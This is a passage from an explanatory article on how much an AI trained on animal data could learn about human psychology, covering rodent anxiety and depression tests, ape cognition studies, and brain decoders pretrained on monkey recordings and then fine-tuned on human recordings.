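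These results suggest that the rodent tests measure something relevant to human anxiety, but they don't prove that the causes are the same. A person might avoid the middle of an open space because they feel watched, for example. Mundorf and Ocklenburg say that researchers have to check what a test measures separately in each species. The sugar test did badly in this kind of check, which matters for anyone planning to use it to develop another drug.

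Robinson starts with tests that detect differences in depressed people and builds versions for rats. Depression tends to bias memory and judgment toward the negative. In Robinson's affective bias test, a rat digs for food in one material after taking a drug, and in a different material on another day without it. Later the rat chooses between the two. Antidepressants make rats favor the material they dug in after taking the drug, while rimonabant, a drug that can cause depression, makes them favor the other material. Single doses produce similar shifts in the emotional memory of healthy volunteers, even when their mood hasn't changed.

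The effective doses in rats are also closer to those that patients take. Robinson helped develop the test, so it would be good for other laboratories to confirm this. But the comparison is much closer than the one between floating and despair. When rats and people do matching tasks, researchers can begin to estimate *t*, the typical gap between species, instead of guessing it. In psychiatry, however, Mundorf and Ocklenburg found mostly isolated studies and theoretical comparisons.

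### When the drug fails but the finding holds

A new drug can fail even if the animal finding behind it is correct. The mechanism has to exist in people, contribute to the illness and respond to a safe dose. The trial has to enroll the right patients, measure the right outcome and keep its funding. If each of these six conditions held 60% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). An approval rate of 5% is therefore consistent with most animal findings about mechanisms being true of people, though it doesn't show that they are.

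Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies* that animal research tends to improve our understanding of mechanisms and shouldn't always lead to immediate cures. He adds that work on promising treatments also stops because trials are expensive or a better treatment comes along. Sueur accepts that money and manufacturing problems end some projects, but replies that when a drug doesn't work in people or proves unexpectedly toxic, the prediction from animals was wrong. That fairly describes the CRF1 drugs. An AI trained on the animal data might have correctly predicted that verucerfont would dampen people's stress responses, but wrongly predicted that drugs like it would treat depression.

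A drug can also succeed without anyone understanding why. Robinson points out that after more than 70 years of research, scientists still don't know how antidepressants improve mood. An AI could learn from videos of swimming rats to pick out antidepressants, and some of its choices might help patients, even if nothing it learned explained why people become depressed.

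## What in human psychology has no animal counterpart to learn from?

Animals have something resembling language, culture that builds up over generations, explicit norms, reasoning about another's beliefs, and a life story, but an important part of each seems to be missing, as it is with prestige and perhaps with the feeling of fear. All five are involved when a woman at dinner gets a message she has been waiting for from her boss. She reads it on a device that took generations of engineers to develop. She knows it is rude to reply at the table, but she thinks he will mistake her silence for laziness, and she has always seen herself as someone who doesn't let people down.

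### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German two-and-a-half-year-olds, who had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school. The children should have done better on every task if people are simply more intelligent than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if people are specialized for learning from each other.

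| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from a noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Telling what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

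The averages fit the second idea well, but about half of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks comes from one three-trial task in which someone demonstrated a solution. That task counts for a third of the social average, and without it the lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

People also designed and ran all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no clear difference whether the animal's partner was a human or one of its own species. But they also note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have been bred to live with people, so some of these tasks may partly measure how used a species is to humans. Monkeys don't always rank below apes and children. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition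 Test Battery*, macaques followed a person's gaze on 57% of trials, compared with 45% for the children.

Upbringing may explain some of the difference. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis based on the helplessness of human babies. A young chimpanzee can go off and explore, but a baby who can't crawl yet can do little except watch its caregivers, and may keep the habit of learning from them.

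### Culture that accumulates

Chimpanzees and orangutans have local traditions of tool use that spread partly through social learning. But *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reports that small children come up with the same kinds of tool use by themselves, so ape traditions seem to consist of things that one individual could invent. People improve on tools they could never have invented alone, probably because they imitate and teach each other. The evidence that apes do either is weak.

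A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose each generation learns a share *p* of the techniques its parents knew and invents one new technique. The number of techniques, *n*, stops growing when *n* = *pn* + 1, which gives

*n* = 1/(1 − *p*)

If we use the chimpanzees' score on the demonstration task, 0.10, as *p*, the group ends up with about 1.1 techniques, hardly more than one generation can invent. With the children's score of 0.86, it ends up with about 7, and if teaching or writing raised *p* to 0.99, it would end up with 100. Three trials with a puzzle are a poor measure of *p*, but the calculation shows that a difference only of degree in how well individuals copy could leave one species with almost no accumulated culture and another with a great deal.

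Culture also changes abilities that look basic. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of how children keep track of where things are. Young children preferred strategies like those great apes prefer, but older children preferred their own culture's, presumably because of how people around them talk about space. An AI might therefore learn more from ape data about a toddler's sense of space than about an adult's.

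### Language

Kanzi, a bonobo, is the best-known animal to have learned a language-like system. He learned to use lexigrams, symbols that stand for words, by watching people rather than through formal lessons. According to *Animals as Communication Partners*, he combined several symbols and followed unusual spoken requests, such as to put the soap in the refrigerator.

Bastos and Krupenye report in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* that Kanzi could also keep track of imaginary juice, correctly identifying where it was after an experimenter had "poured" it. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science, in *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, that this is still far from what two-year-olds do, because they make up such games themselves.

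Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) point out in *Darwin's mistake* that no animal has clearly mastered grammar, even after decades of training. The missing features they list include abstract grammatical categories, phrases nested inside other phrases, and small words like "of" and "the". They also found no evidence that animals trained with symbols reason any better than other animals about hidden causes or other minds.

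Language probably isn't the whole difference between human and animal minds, because people who lack it still think in recognizably human ways. Penn and colleagues describe a man who could no longer speak or understand sentences and had lost words like "beliefs" and "wants". He still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other people's thoughts. But he had used language for years before losing it, and it may have shaped his brain permanently. Deaf children with little exposure to language are a better test. Some have invented sign systems with their own grammar, which no ape has done.

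The lack of language in animal data is a problem for an AI, even if much of human reasoning doesn't need language. The woman's worries about her boss came to her largely in words, and an AI can't learn the content of the message from mouse recordings, which contain no words.

### Norms

In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, bonobos traded tokens for food and refused the trade more often when a partner was getting something better. Earlier research had suggested that chimpanzees refuse unequal trades because they are disappointed in the person handing out the food, but that could not explain the bonobos' refusals.

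A bonobo that objects to getting less than its partner may only be protecting its own interests. A norm also applies when someone else is the victim, and people will punish a stranger for breaking it. These experiments didn't test whether a bonobo objects when another bonobo gets less, or whether it would refuse an unfair advantage for itself. Refusing a token also can't show that the animal has a general rule in mind.

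Human norms also vary in ways that a general dislike of inequality would not predict. Replying to a message at dinner might be rude in one family and normal in another, and a woman might know that her boss's family has a different rule from hers. An AI could learn from bonobos that unequal treatment tends to cause trouble, but it would have to learn the rules about replying to messages at dinner from people.

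### A difference of degree or of kind?

Penn and colleagues argue, against Darwin, that the minds of humans and other animals differ in kind and not just in degree. They accept that people and animals share many mental processes and that animals can learn relations they perceive, such as one object being bigger than another. But they think only people can reason systematically about relations between relations. Even preschool children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

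Many animals that seem to understand "same" and "different" may be doing something simpler. In one experiment, two baboons and two people saw a sample of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and had to choose another display with the same property. Both species learned this. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance whenever the two icons differed.

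We would expect this if the baboons were judging how varied the display looked. One measure of variety is entropy, which for *n* different icons is log₂ *n*. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, two have 1, and identical icons have 0. An animal that can tell 4 from 0 may have trouble telling 1 from 0, but the number of icons hardly matters to someone with the concept of "different".

Penn and colleagues think the same limit affects how animals understand physical causes. Capuchin monkeys had to push food out of a clear tube with a stick without letting it fall through a hole in the middle. One of four learned to do this, after about 90 tries. The experimenters then turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and harmless, but the monkey still pushed the food away from it. Three of seven chimpanzees also learned to avoid the hole, and none of them treated it differently when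 it was harmless. Three-year-old children learn to keep the food out of the hole within a few tries. But avoiding a harmless hole has no drawback, so a monkey might do it out of habit even if it knew the hole was harmless.

Penn and colleagues apply the argument to social rank as well. Researchers played baboons recordings of calls that sounded as if a lower-ranking female had defeated a higher-ranking one. The baboons looked longer when the two females came from different families, which the researchers took as evidence that baboons organize their group by both family and rank. Penn and colleagues reply that the baboons may simply have learned that fights between families cause more trouble. They add that if the baboons had the whole hierarchy in mind, they should have been more surprised when a very low-ranking female seemed to beat a very high-ranking one than when a female seemed to beat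 the one ranked just above her, but they were not.

The replies mostly accept that the gap exists but dispute what it means. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) says the gap looks so wide because our closest relatives, the other hominids, are all extinct, and that it is too early to trace the gap to a single trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might learn more advanced relational thinking if researchers gave them the right earlier experiences. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the gap comes from the external symbols people have created.

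A more recent experiment challenges the idea that apes can't think about evidence. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda looked for food in boxes and got either a weak clue, such as the sound of food rattling, or a strong one, such as seeing the food. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports that they kept to their first choice when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and changed their minds when the evidence against it was stronger. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees explicitly weigh one piece of evidence against another. That would mean comparing two relations, each between a clue and a box, which is close to what Penn and colleagues say animals can't do.

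### What someone else believes

Researchers have disagreed most sharply over whether animals understand that others have beliefs. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* describes a classic test of this understanding in children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, a child has to ignore where the marble is and think about where Sally believes it is. Children usually fail until they are about four.

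Apes can't answer questions about what someone else believes, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tracked their eyes instead in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). The apes watched a film in which an apelike character hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. The character later left without the man seeing, and the man came to look for him. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as the man approached, 20 looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed the character was. In a second film, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed the stone was. The first result could plausibly be chance (p = 0.098), but the second is stronger evidence (p = 0.016).

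Apes could anticipate where a person with a false belief will search by using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without understanding belief. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, using two barriers that looked the same from a distance. Some apes learned that their barrier was opaque, while others learned that they could see through theirs from close up. All the apes then watched a man go behind such a barrier while someone moved and then removed an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque spent more time looking at the place where the man had last seen the object, and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first. An ape could still have used the simple rule, combined with what it knew about the barrier, so the experiment is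 better evidence that apes understand what others can see than that they understand beliefs.

The looking test is in doubt because it doesn't work reliably in people. Kulke et al. (2018) repeated four influential versions, and only one gave the original result. That one also failed once the researchers removed some flaws in its design. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) also failed to reproduce the result of the infant experiment that Krupenye and colleagues copied. If people who certainly understand beliefs don't look in the predicted place, it is hard to know what an ape's looking means.

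Tests that require an ape to do something avoid this problem. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) found that the apes' help depended on whether the person had a true or a false belief. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) found that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. But only three bonobos were tested, and an outside researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two" of them showed the effect.

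Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, thinks the bonobos may just have learned when pointing helps them get food. If the partner had seen the food, a bonobo always got it, so pointing made no difference. If a screen had blocked the partner's view, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only a third of the time, so pointing could raise its chances to as high as 100%. It could learn to point whenever there was a screen, without thinking about what the partner knew. In experiments by Tauzin and colleagues that gave no chance for such practice, human infants changed how they pointed to give an uninformed partner more useful information, and apes did not.

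The evidence that apes keep track of what others have seen is fairly good, and the evidence that they understand false beliefs is mixed. Even if they do, none of these experiments tests anything close to what the woman is doing. She is thinking about what her boss will believe about her reasons for not replying, rather than about where an object is.

### A life story

Some animals remember particular events in detail. Penn and colleagues describe scrub-jays, birds that store food for later. Each jay hid food in two trays, with a different bird watching each tray. The jay later moved more of the food if one of those birds was present, mostly from the tray that bird had seen. The jays apparently remembered what they had hidden, where, when and who was watching.

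A life story requires more than memories of events. The woman connects events with reasons, as when she explains that she takes work seriously because her father lost his job. She leaves things out, changes the explanation as she gets older, and sometimes does things because they fit the story. Neither the jays' behavior nor the ability of chimpanzees and orangutans to recognize themselves in a mirror is evidence of any of this. But researchers usually learn about a life story by asking for it, so if an animal had one, they would have trouble detecting it.

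### Predicting human choices from a few principles

Researchers also rarely need to know a person's life story to predict what that person will do in a laboratory. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model built from a few established principles and fitted to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments with people. The model takes a written transcript of everything a volunteer saw and did, including the instructions, converted into speech sounds, and gives a probability for each button the volunteer might press next.

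CORE has six layers of associative memory, which link one thing to another as a rat links a tone to a shock. With a single link, the memory changes at each step like this:

new memory = *α* × old memory + *β* × (input − *α* × old memory)

Here *α* is the share of the old memory that survives forgetting, *β* is the learning rate, and the part in brackets is a prediction error. If the old memory is 0.5, *α* is 0.9, *β* is 0.4 and the input is 1, forgetting reduces the memory to 0.45, the error is 0.55, and the new memory is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67. If nothing is forgotten (*α* = 1), this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule that explained the rat's fear of the tone. But here, unlike in that rule, *α* and *β* depend on the context.

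Binz and Schulz kept some choices aside for testing. Their totals imply that CORE gave an average probability of about 64% to what people did (the geometric average, as in DataDIVER). Centaur, a far larger language model trained on human behavior, gave about 52%. The test choices came from new sessions of the same studies, so this doesn't show how well CORE would predict choices in a new experiment.

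Binz and Schulz also tested CORE in simulated experiments, where it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original researchers had reported in people.

| Area | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 |

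CORE did best at exploration and reinforcement learning, the areas that researchers have studied most in animals, and worst at language and social judgment, which depends most on learned content. Binz and Schulz attribute the low score partly to knowledge about language, numbers and the world that people pick up outside the laboratory. For example, CORE failed to notice ungrammatical sentences and didn't interpret compound words as people do. But the scores alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Language and social judgment scored 58%, only slightly below the 67% for the three areas above it taken together. CORE may also have done so well at exploration and reinforcement learning because those experiments were among the most common in its training data.

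Animal research could not have produced CORE. Researchers studied prediction errors and associative learning in animals long before CORE, but all 452,608 of its adjustable numbers, including those that determine what it remembers and forgets, come from fitting it to people. Those numbers also let it use instructions written in English, which mice never receive. Of the four principles that Binz and Schulz tested by removal, prediction errors have the closest connection to the animal work and mattered least. Without them, CORE's error score on the test choices rose by less than 2%. With one layer of memory instead of six, it rose by 38%, and the model reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects.

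The experiments also cover a narrow sample of what people do. Volunteers pressed buttons in deliberately simple situations, usually for less than an hour. CORE starts each session with an empty memory, so it can't represent anything a volunteer learned last year. Binz and Schulz say that giving it a long-term memory would require data collected from the same people over weeks or months, preferably in their ordinary lives.

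## Do AI models trained on animal recordings work on people?

CORE's parameters were all fitted to human data, but engineers who build brain implants have taken networks trained on monkey recordings and tested them on people.

Most of these implants are for people with paralysis. Surgeons place small grids of electrodes in the areas of the cortex that control movement, and a program called a decoder infers from the signals what the person is trying to do. Ideally, a decoder would learn from recordings of brain activity paired with the movement it caused. Paralyzed patients can't provide those, as Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023) point out in *From monkeys to humans*, but monkeys can provide hours of such recordings. But most decoders work for only one species or a narrow range of tasks, according to *UniBCI* (2026).

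### From reaching to handwriting

In *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025) pretrained a decoder called POSSM on 140 recording sessions from monkeys. The monkeys reached for targets or moved through a maze on a screen, and the model learned to infer hand velocity from the spikes of 24,504 units. The researchers then fine-tuned it on recordings from one person with a paralyzed hand, who imagined writing characters and drawing straight lines. The model had to identify each character or line from 1.6 seconds of brain activity.

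They tried three versions, which differ in how the network carries information forward in time.

| Version of POSSM | Correct with human data only | Correct with monkey pretraining first |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Mamba | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| S4D | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Monkey pretraining helped all three versions, but it helped most the versions that did worst without it. A plain S4D network, without the rest of POSSM's design, got 95.5% right with no monkey data. It is fairer to compare the best result without monkey data, 95.8%, with the best result with it, 97.7%. By that measure, pretraining cut mistakes from about 4.2 to 2.3 per 100 characters.

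Model size may explain part of this gain. In the monkey experiments, the pretrained GRU version had 7.9 million parameters, while the versions trained on a single session had 0.47 million. If the handwriting models differed in the same way, the pretrained ones had an advantage unrelated to the monkey data.

In *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding*, Mao, Krishna and colleagues (2026) removed that problem by comparing models of the same size. Their training method, MOJO, also hides parts of a recording and trains the model to fill them in, so the model can learn from recordings without labels for the animal's movements. Accuracy was 97.7% with monkey pretraining and 95.3% without, and it varied by only about 0.4 points between training runs. This strengthens the result, but it isn't an independent replication, because the recordings came from the same person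 and all five researchers had also worked on POSSM.

### Adding monkeys to a speech decoder

The largest test of this kind, in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, used BIT, a model that turns brain activity into sentences. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on about 98 hours of recordings from people and 269 hours from monkeys, again by hiding parts of the recordings. They then fine-tuned it for two people, T12 and T15, who have ALS, a paralyzing disease. Both tried to speak sentences aloud and, in a separate task, only imagined speaking them.

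The table gives the share of speech sounds that the decoder got wrong.

| Task | No pretraining | Human recordings | Human and monkey recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12, attempted speech | 17.3% | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| T15, attempted speech | 8.9% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| T12, imagined speech | 25.0% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| T15, imagined speech | 21.2% | 18.8% | 17.9% |

Pretraining reduced errors most for imagined speech, where the decoder had only 500 to 712 sentences to learn from, compared with more than 10,000 for attempted speech. Adding monkeys helped in all four cases. On average, though, the human recordings removed 2.6 points of error and the monkey recordings another 1.1, although there were almost three times as many hours from monkeys. An hour of human data was therefore worth about six hours of monkey data. (T12's attempted speech is an exception, since the monkeys helped slightly more than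 the people did.)

That ratio probably exaggerates the difference between the species. The researchers added the monkey data second, when there was less left to improve, and they didn't test a model pretrained only on monkeys. The tasks also differed. People had been speaking or writing, while the monkeys had mostly been reaching, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably why the human data helped more.

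The test closest to monkey-only pretraining left out all human speech data, so most of the remaining data came from monkeys. In one version of the system, the share of wrong words in attempted speech rose from 6.4% to 7.2% for T12 and from 4.1% to 4.4% for T15. In another version, it fell slightly for both. The monkey recordings, together with some other human recordings, could apparently make up for much of the missing human speech data.

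BIT also needs extensive knowledge of English, which it doesn't get from the monkeys' or patients' brain recordings. To turn speech sounds into sentences, one version uses a language model built from 634 million written sentences, and the other uses a large language model.

### What carries over

To see what a monkey can contribute to a person's decoder, it helps to follow a spike through POSSM.

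1. The model records which unit fired and when. It looks up a list of numbers that it has learned for that unit.
2. It combines all the spikes from 50 milliseconds into a single summary.
3. It uses the summary to update a running memory of the recent activity.
4. It reads its answer from the last few states of that memory.

The model has to learn new lists for step 1, because no neuron in the person corresponds to a particular neuron in the monkey. The output in step 4 also has to change, since the monkey model gave the velocity of a hand and the human model has to choose a character. The monkey recordings can help mostly in steps 2 and 3, which hold general patterns in how groups of neurons fire and how their activity develops during a movement. For the handwriting test, the researchers eventually let fine-tuning change those steps too.

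Here is a much simpler decoder with the same division. Suppose one unit fires more when the hand moves right and another when it moves left. Every 50 milliseconds the decoder calculates

new velocity = 0.8 × old velocity + 2 × (right spikes − left spikes)

where a positive velocity means rightward, in centimeters per second. If the right unit keeps firing three times per step and the left unit once, the velocity settles at 20, because 0.8 × 20 + 2 × 2 = 20. The 0.8 reflects the fact that hands don't change speed instantly, which is as true of people as of monkeys. But in a person, the first electrode might happen to pick up the "left" unit. A decoder that kept the monkey's labels would then settle at −20, moving the cursor at the right speed in the wrong direction. A little human data would correct the labels, and the 0.8 could stay.

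One of BIT's failures is consistent with this. The decoder did significantly worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it to recognize speech sounds from several people at once than when they trained it on one person. Yet pretraining on many people's unlabeled signals helped. They suggest that people differ in how their brain activity relates to what they are doing. If so, what a decoder learns about the general character of one person's signals applies to another person more easily than what it learns about their meaning, and there is little reason to expect the meaning to transfer better from a monkey.

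The benefit doesn't seem to require similar tasks. Mao and colleagues pretrained a model on monkeys reaching, then trained it on both monkeys and mice looking at pictures. After fine-tuning, it identified the picture a mouse was seeing 94.6% of the time, compared with 94.1% for a model pretrained only on mice. When the models relearned little more than the lists for individual units, the gap was larger, 93.2% against 91.5%. These differences are small and come from four test sessions. If they are real, something in recordings from reaching monkeys helps a model identify what a mouse is seeing, and it is very unlikely to be a shared motive.

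The same is true of the handwriting decoder, which can recognize an imagined *m* because it has learned the motor cortex activity that occurs when someone intends to write that letter. Its training would not enable it to identify who the person is writing to or what reply they hope for.

### Robots instead of monkeys

If pretraining on monkey data helped because monkeys and people have similar minds, pretraining on robot data should help much less. *NeuroPB* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a relevant comparison, although its pretraining used movement paths, not brain recordings.

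Researchers hid parts of each robot path and trained a network to fill them in. A second network then learned to match a macaque's brain activity to the first network's description of the macaque's movement, and a small decoder reconstructed the path. On a task where macaques moved a cursor from the center of a screen to one of eight targets, pretraining on robot paths raised the share of variation in movement that the system explained from 84% to 95%. When the targets could appear anywhere, the share rose from 76% to 85%.

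The system did about as well with 500 robot paths as with a similar amount of data on macaque movements. It did better with 5,000 robot paths, which also covered a wider range of tasks, than with either of those datasets. The useful information was apparently about movement in general, such as how a path curves or slows as it nears a target. A gain from pretraining on another species therefore doesn't have to come from shared psychology.

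This control included no human participants, and it doesn't show that robot data could replace the monkey brain recordings that POSSM and BIT learned from. People had also steered the robots by remote control, so some of what the network learned might be specific to the way people move things. A cleaner test would be to pretrain a handwriting decoder on simulated spikes that have realistic timing but don't come from an animal, and measure how much of the benefit from monkey data remained.

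### Models that saw no human data

All the human results for POSSM, MOJO and BIT came after fine-tuning on human recordings, so none of them shows how well a decoder trained only on animal recordings would decode a person's brain activity.

A model trained on animal recordings would probably do very badly on people. Mao and colleagues found that without any labeled data from a new session, their model did little better than chance, even with a monkey from its training data. With labels for a few stray movements, typically less than 1% of the session, it accounted for about 52% of the variation in a familiar monkey's hand velocity. For an unfamiliar monkey, it accounted for between 0% and 29%, and a person would presumably be harder still.

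Models that recognize behavior from wearable motion sensors have similar trouble transferring between animal species. In *Cross-Species Behavioral Representation Learning Using Domain-Adversarial Adaptation on Wearable IMU Signals*, direct transfer scored an average of 0.345, where 1 is perfect. Training the model to ignore differences between the species raised the score to 0.711. Such training normally needs at least some unlabeled data from the new species, and an AI trained only on animal data wouldn't have any from people.

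Single cells are an exception. *Language as the Interface* (2026) describes a model that links the genes active in a neuron to the neuron's electrical behavior. After training on neurons from the mouse visual cortex, and without any training on human cells, it predicted 18 of 25 electrical characteristics of human neurons better than chance. It kept 47% of the correlation that such a model achieves when the training and test cells come from the same source. A model trained on 612 human neurons and tested on mouse neurons kept 63%, so the variability of the human recordings may limit performance more than the difference between species does.

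We would expect this if mice and people share many types of brain cell. But it is limited evidence about psychology, since knowing how a neuron fires doesn't reveal what the person or animal wants. The model also takes in each recording as a written description, so human language is still part of the method.

In behavior, *Cross-species behavior analysis with attention-based domain-adversarial deep neural networks* (2021) comes closest to an exception. Maekawa, Higashide and colleagues trained a network on the speed of worms and mice, some healthy and some with a damaged dopamine system. The network had to distinguish the healthy animals from the others using features that didn't reveal the species. This pushed it toward signs of low dopamine that don't depend on an animal's size or whether it has legs.

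The researchers then examined which parts of each recording the network relied on, and derived the rule that animals with a damaged dopamine system can't keep up a high speed. They tested this rule on people wearing pressure sensors on their feet, and it also separated patients with Parkinson's disease from healthy people (p = 0.03). The network's training data included no human recordings.

However, the researchers tested only the rule on people, not the network, so the finding transferred but we don't know whether the trained model would have. They also already knew that Parkinson's disease involves a loss of dopamine, which told them which people to compare. The effect size is positive for mice and negative for people, which might mean only that the researchers subtracted the groups in a different order, or that the difference ran the opposite way in people. If the rule does hold, an AI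 with only animal data could have discovered something true about how patients walk, but not about their destinations or their reasons for walking.

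## What do animal datasets reveal about people indirectly?

The network that learned to detect signs of low dopamine received only the movement speeds of worms and mice as input. Few animal datasets contain so little. Many also include information about people, in the papers, task designs and labels, and in traces of the people who stood next to the cage.

### Papers about mice

Readers of biomedical papers assume the subjects were human unless told otherwise, as Triunfol and Gouveia (2021) point out in *What’s not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* They looked at 623 Alzheimer's papers that used mice, and 218 of the titles (35%) didn't mention the mice. An AI that read only those titles could learn many false things about patients, since mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's and nearly all the drugs that did well in animals have failed in people.

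Journalists also often leave mice out of their headlines about mouse studies. News headlines mentioned mice 46% of the time when the paper's title did, and 10% of the time when it didn't. Most of that gap came from one website that copies titles word for word. Without the copied headlines, the figures were 20% and 14%, so titles seem to influence journalists only slightly. Anyone who searched headlines for "mice" to separate animal text from human text would misclassify most articles about mouse studies as human.

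Reporting guidelines also give authors a reason to write about people. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) sets out a checklist for papers on animal experiments. Under two of its 21 items, authors should explain, where appropriate, how their work is relevant to human biology. More than a thousand journals had endorsed the previous version, but most papers still left out important information listed in it.

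It's harder than it sounds to sort a paper into statements about animals and statements about people. Burdge, Jhumka and colleagues (2025), in *Remote automated delivery of mechanical stimuli coupled to brain recordings*, built a robot arm that touches or pricks the paws of mice, so that researchers can measure pain responses without being in the room. The abstract has nine sentences, which sort roughly like this:

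| Subject | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot or the method | 6 | The arm is faster and more accurate |
| Mice | 2 | Mice settled down sooner with no experimenter present |
| People | 1 | Testing by hand is slow, takes training and is physically awkward |

The sentence about people concerns experimenters, not patients, and filtering it out would also remove much of the reason for building the robot. Burdge and colleagues end with the brain's control of pain, but don't say whose brain. Their introduction has more about patients, including the fact that antibodies against a molecule called CGRP block pain in rodents and also treat migraine in people. Papers on mental illness often include facts about patients in the abstract. Robinson's abstract, on tasks for rodents, cites more than 80 million antidepressant prescriptions in the UK in 2024.

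### A task built for people

If developers removed the papers, they would still have the experiments, and researchers designed some of those to answer questions about people. One example is the two-step task, which *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes in its original human form. A person chooses left or right, and each choice usually leads to its own colored screen but sometimes leads to the other one. The person then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The task separates two ways of choosing. A model-free chooser repeats whatever earned a reward last time, while a model-based chooser plans, using knowledge of which screen each choice usually leads to.

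*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes a version of the task for rats. The rat pokes its nose into one of two holes. Hole A opens a water port on the left 80% of the time and one on the right 20% of the time, and hole B does the reverse. Each port gives water on either 80% or 20% of visits, and the odds switch without warning.

Suppose the rat picks A, the right port unexpectedly opens, and the rat gets water. A model-free rat will tend to pick A again. A rat that plans will switch to B, because B usually opens the right port. If the right port is now more likely to give water than the left, choosing B gives water with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and choosing A with probability 0.32.

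The analysis methods came from human research too. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* describes an experiment in which researchers analyzed rats' choices on a task using models like those used for people. The rats planned less when the researchers silenced either of two brain regions, which showed that the regions help cause planning. Human brain scans had shown only an association. Psychologists commonly use the same task to study poor planning in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

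Researchers can't explain a task's rules to a rat, and *Hierarchical Action Control* reports that rats at first behaved as if the task had only one stage. Researchers make up for this with long training, but *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* warns that a well-trained animal can learn a fixed habit for each situation, such as always choosing one hole while the left port is giving rewards, and that this habit looks very much like planning.

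Without any words, a record of the rat's task is a series of pokes, sounds and drops of water. An AI might notice that the 80:20 connections make the task harder for the rat but also make two kinds of learner behave differently. A very capable AI might conclude that whoever built the box wanted to tell those learners apart. It might guess from the shocks, narrow tubes and sugar water in thousands of other datasets that the builders were interested in threats, rank and pleasure. It would have trouble telling whether the builders had such experiences themselves or only studied animals that did.

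The choice of tasks can't carry much information. If each laboratory picks from a list of 1,000 equally likely tasks, each choice carries log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The choices behind 10,000 datasets then carry at most 100,000 bits, about as much as a 2,000-word article in plain text. The real amount would be much smaller because laboratories copy each other, although details such as the timing of each task would add some. An AI that didn't know what else was on the list would also struggle to interpret the choices.

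### What "anxiety-like" adds

Labels connect an animal's behavior to a human category. In a 2026 experiment on rats, *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala*, "anxiety-like behavior" means the percentage of time and entries in the open arms of a plus-shaped platform during a five-minute test. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) explains that such tests focus on face validity, following the DSM. This American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines disorders by their symptoms. Researchers also count a mouse's head twitches to judge whether a drug causes hallucinations, though Robinson notes that what underlies the twitching is poorly understood.

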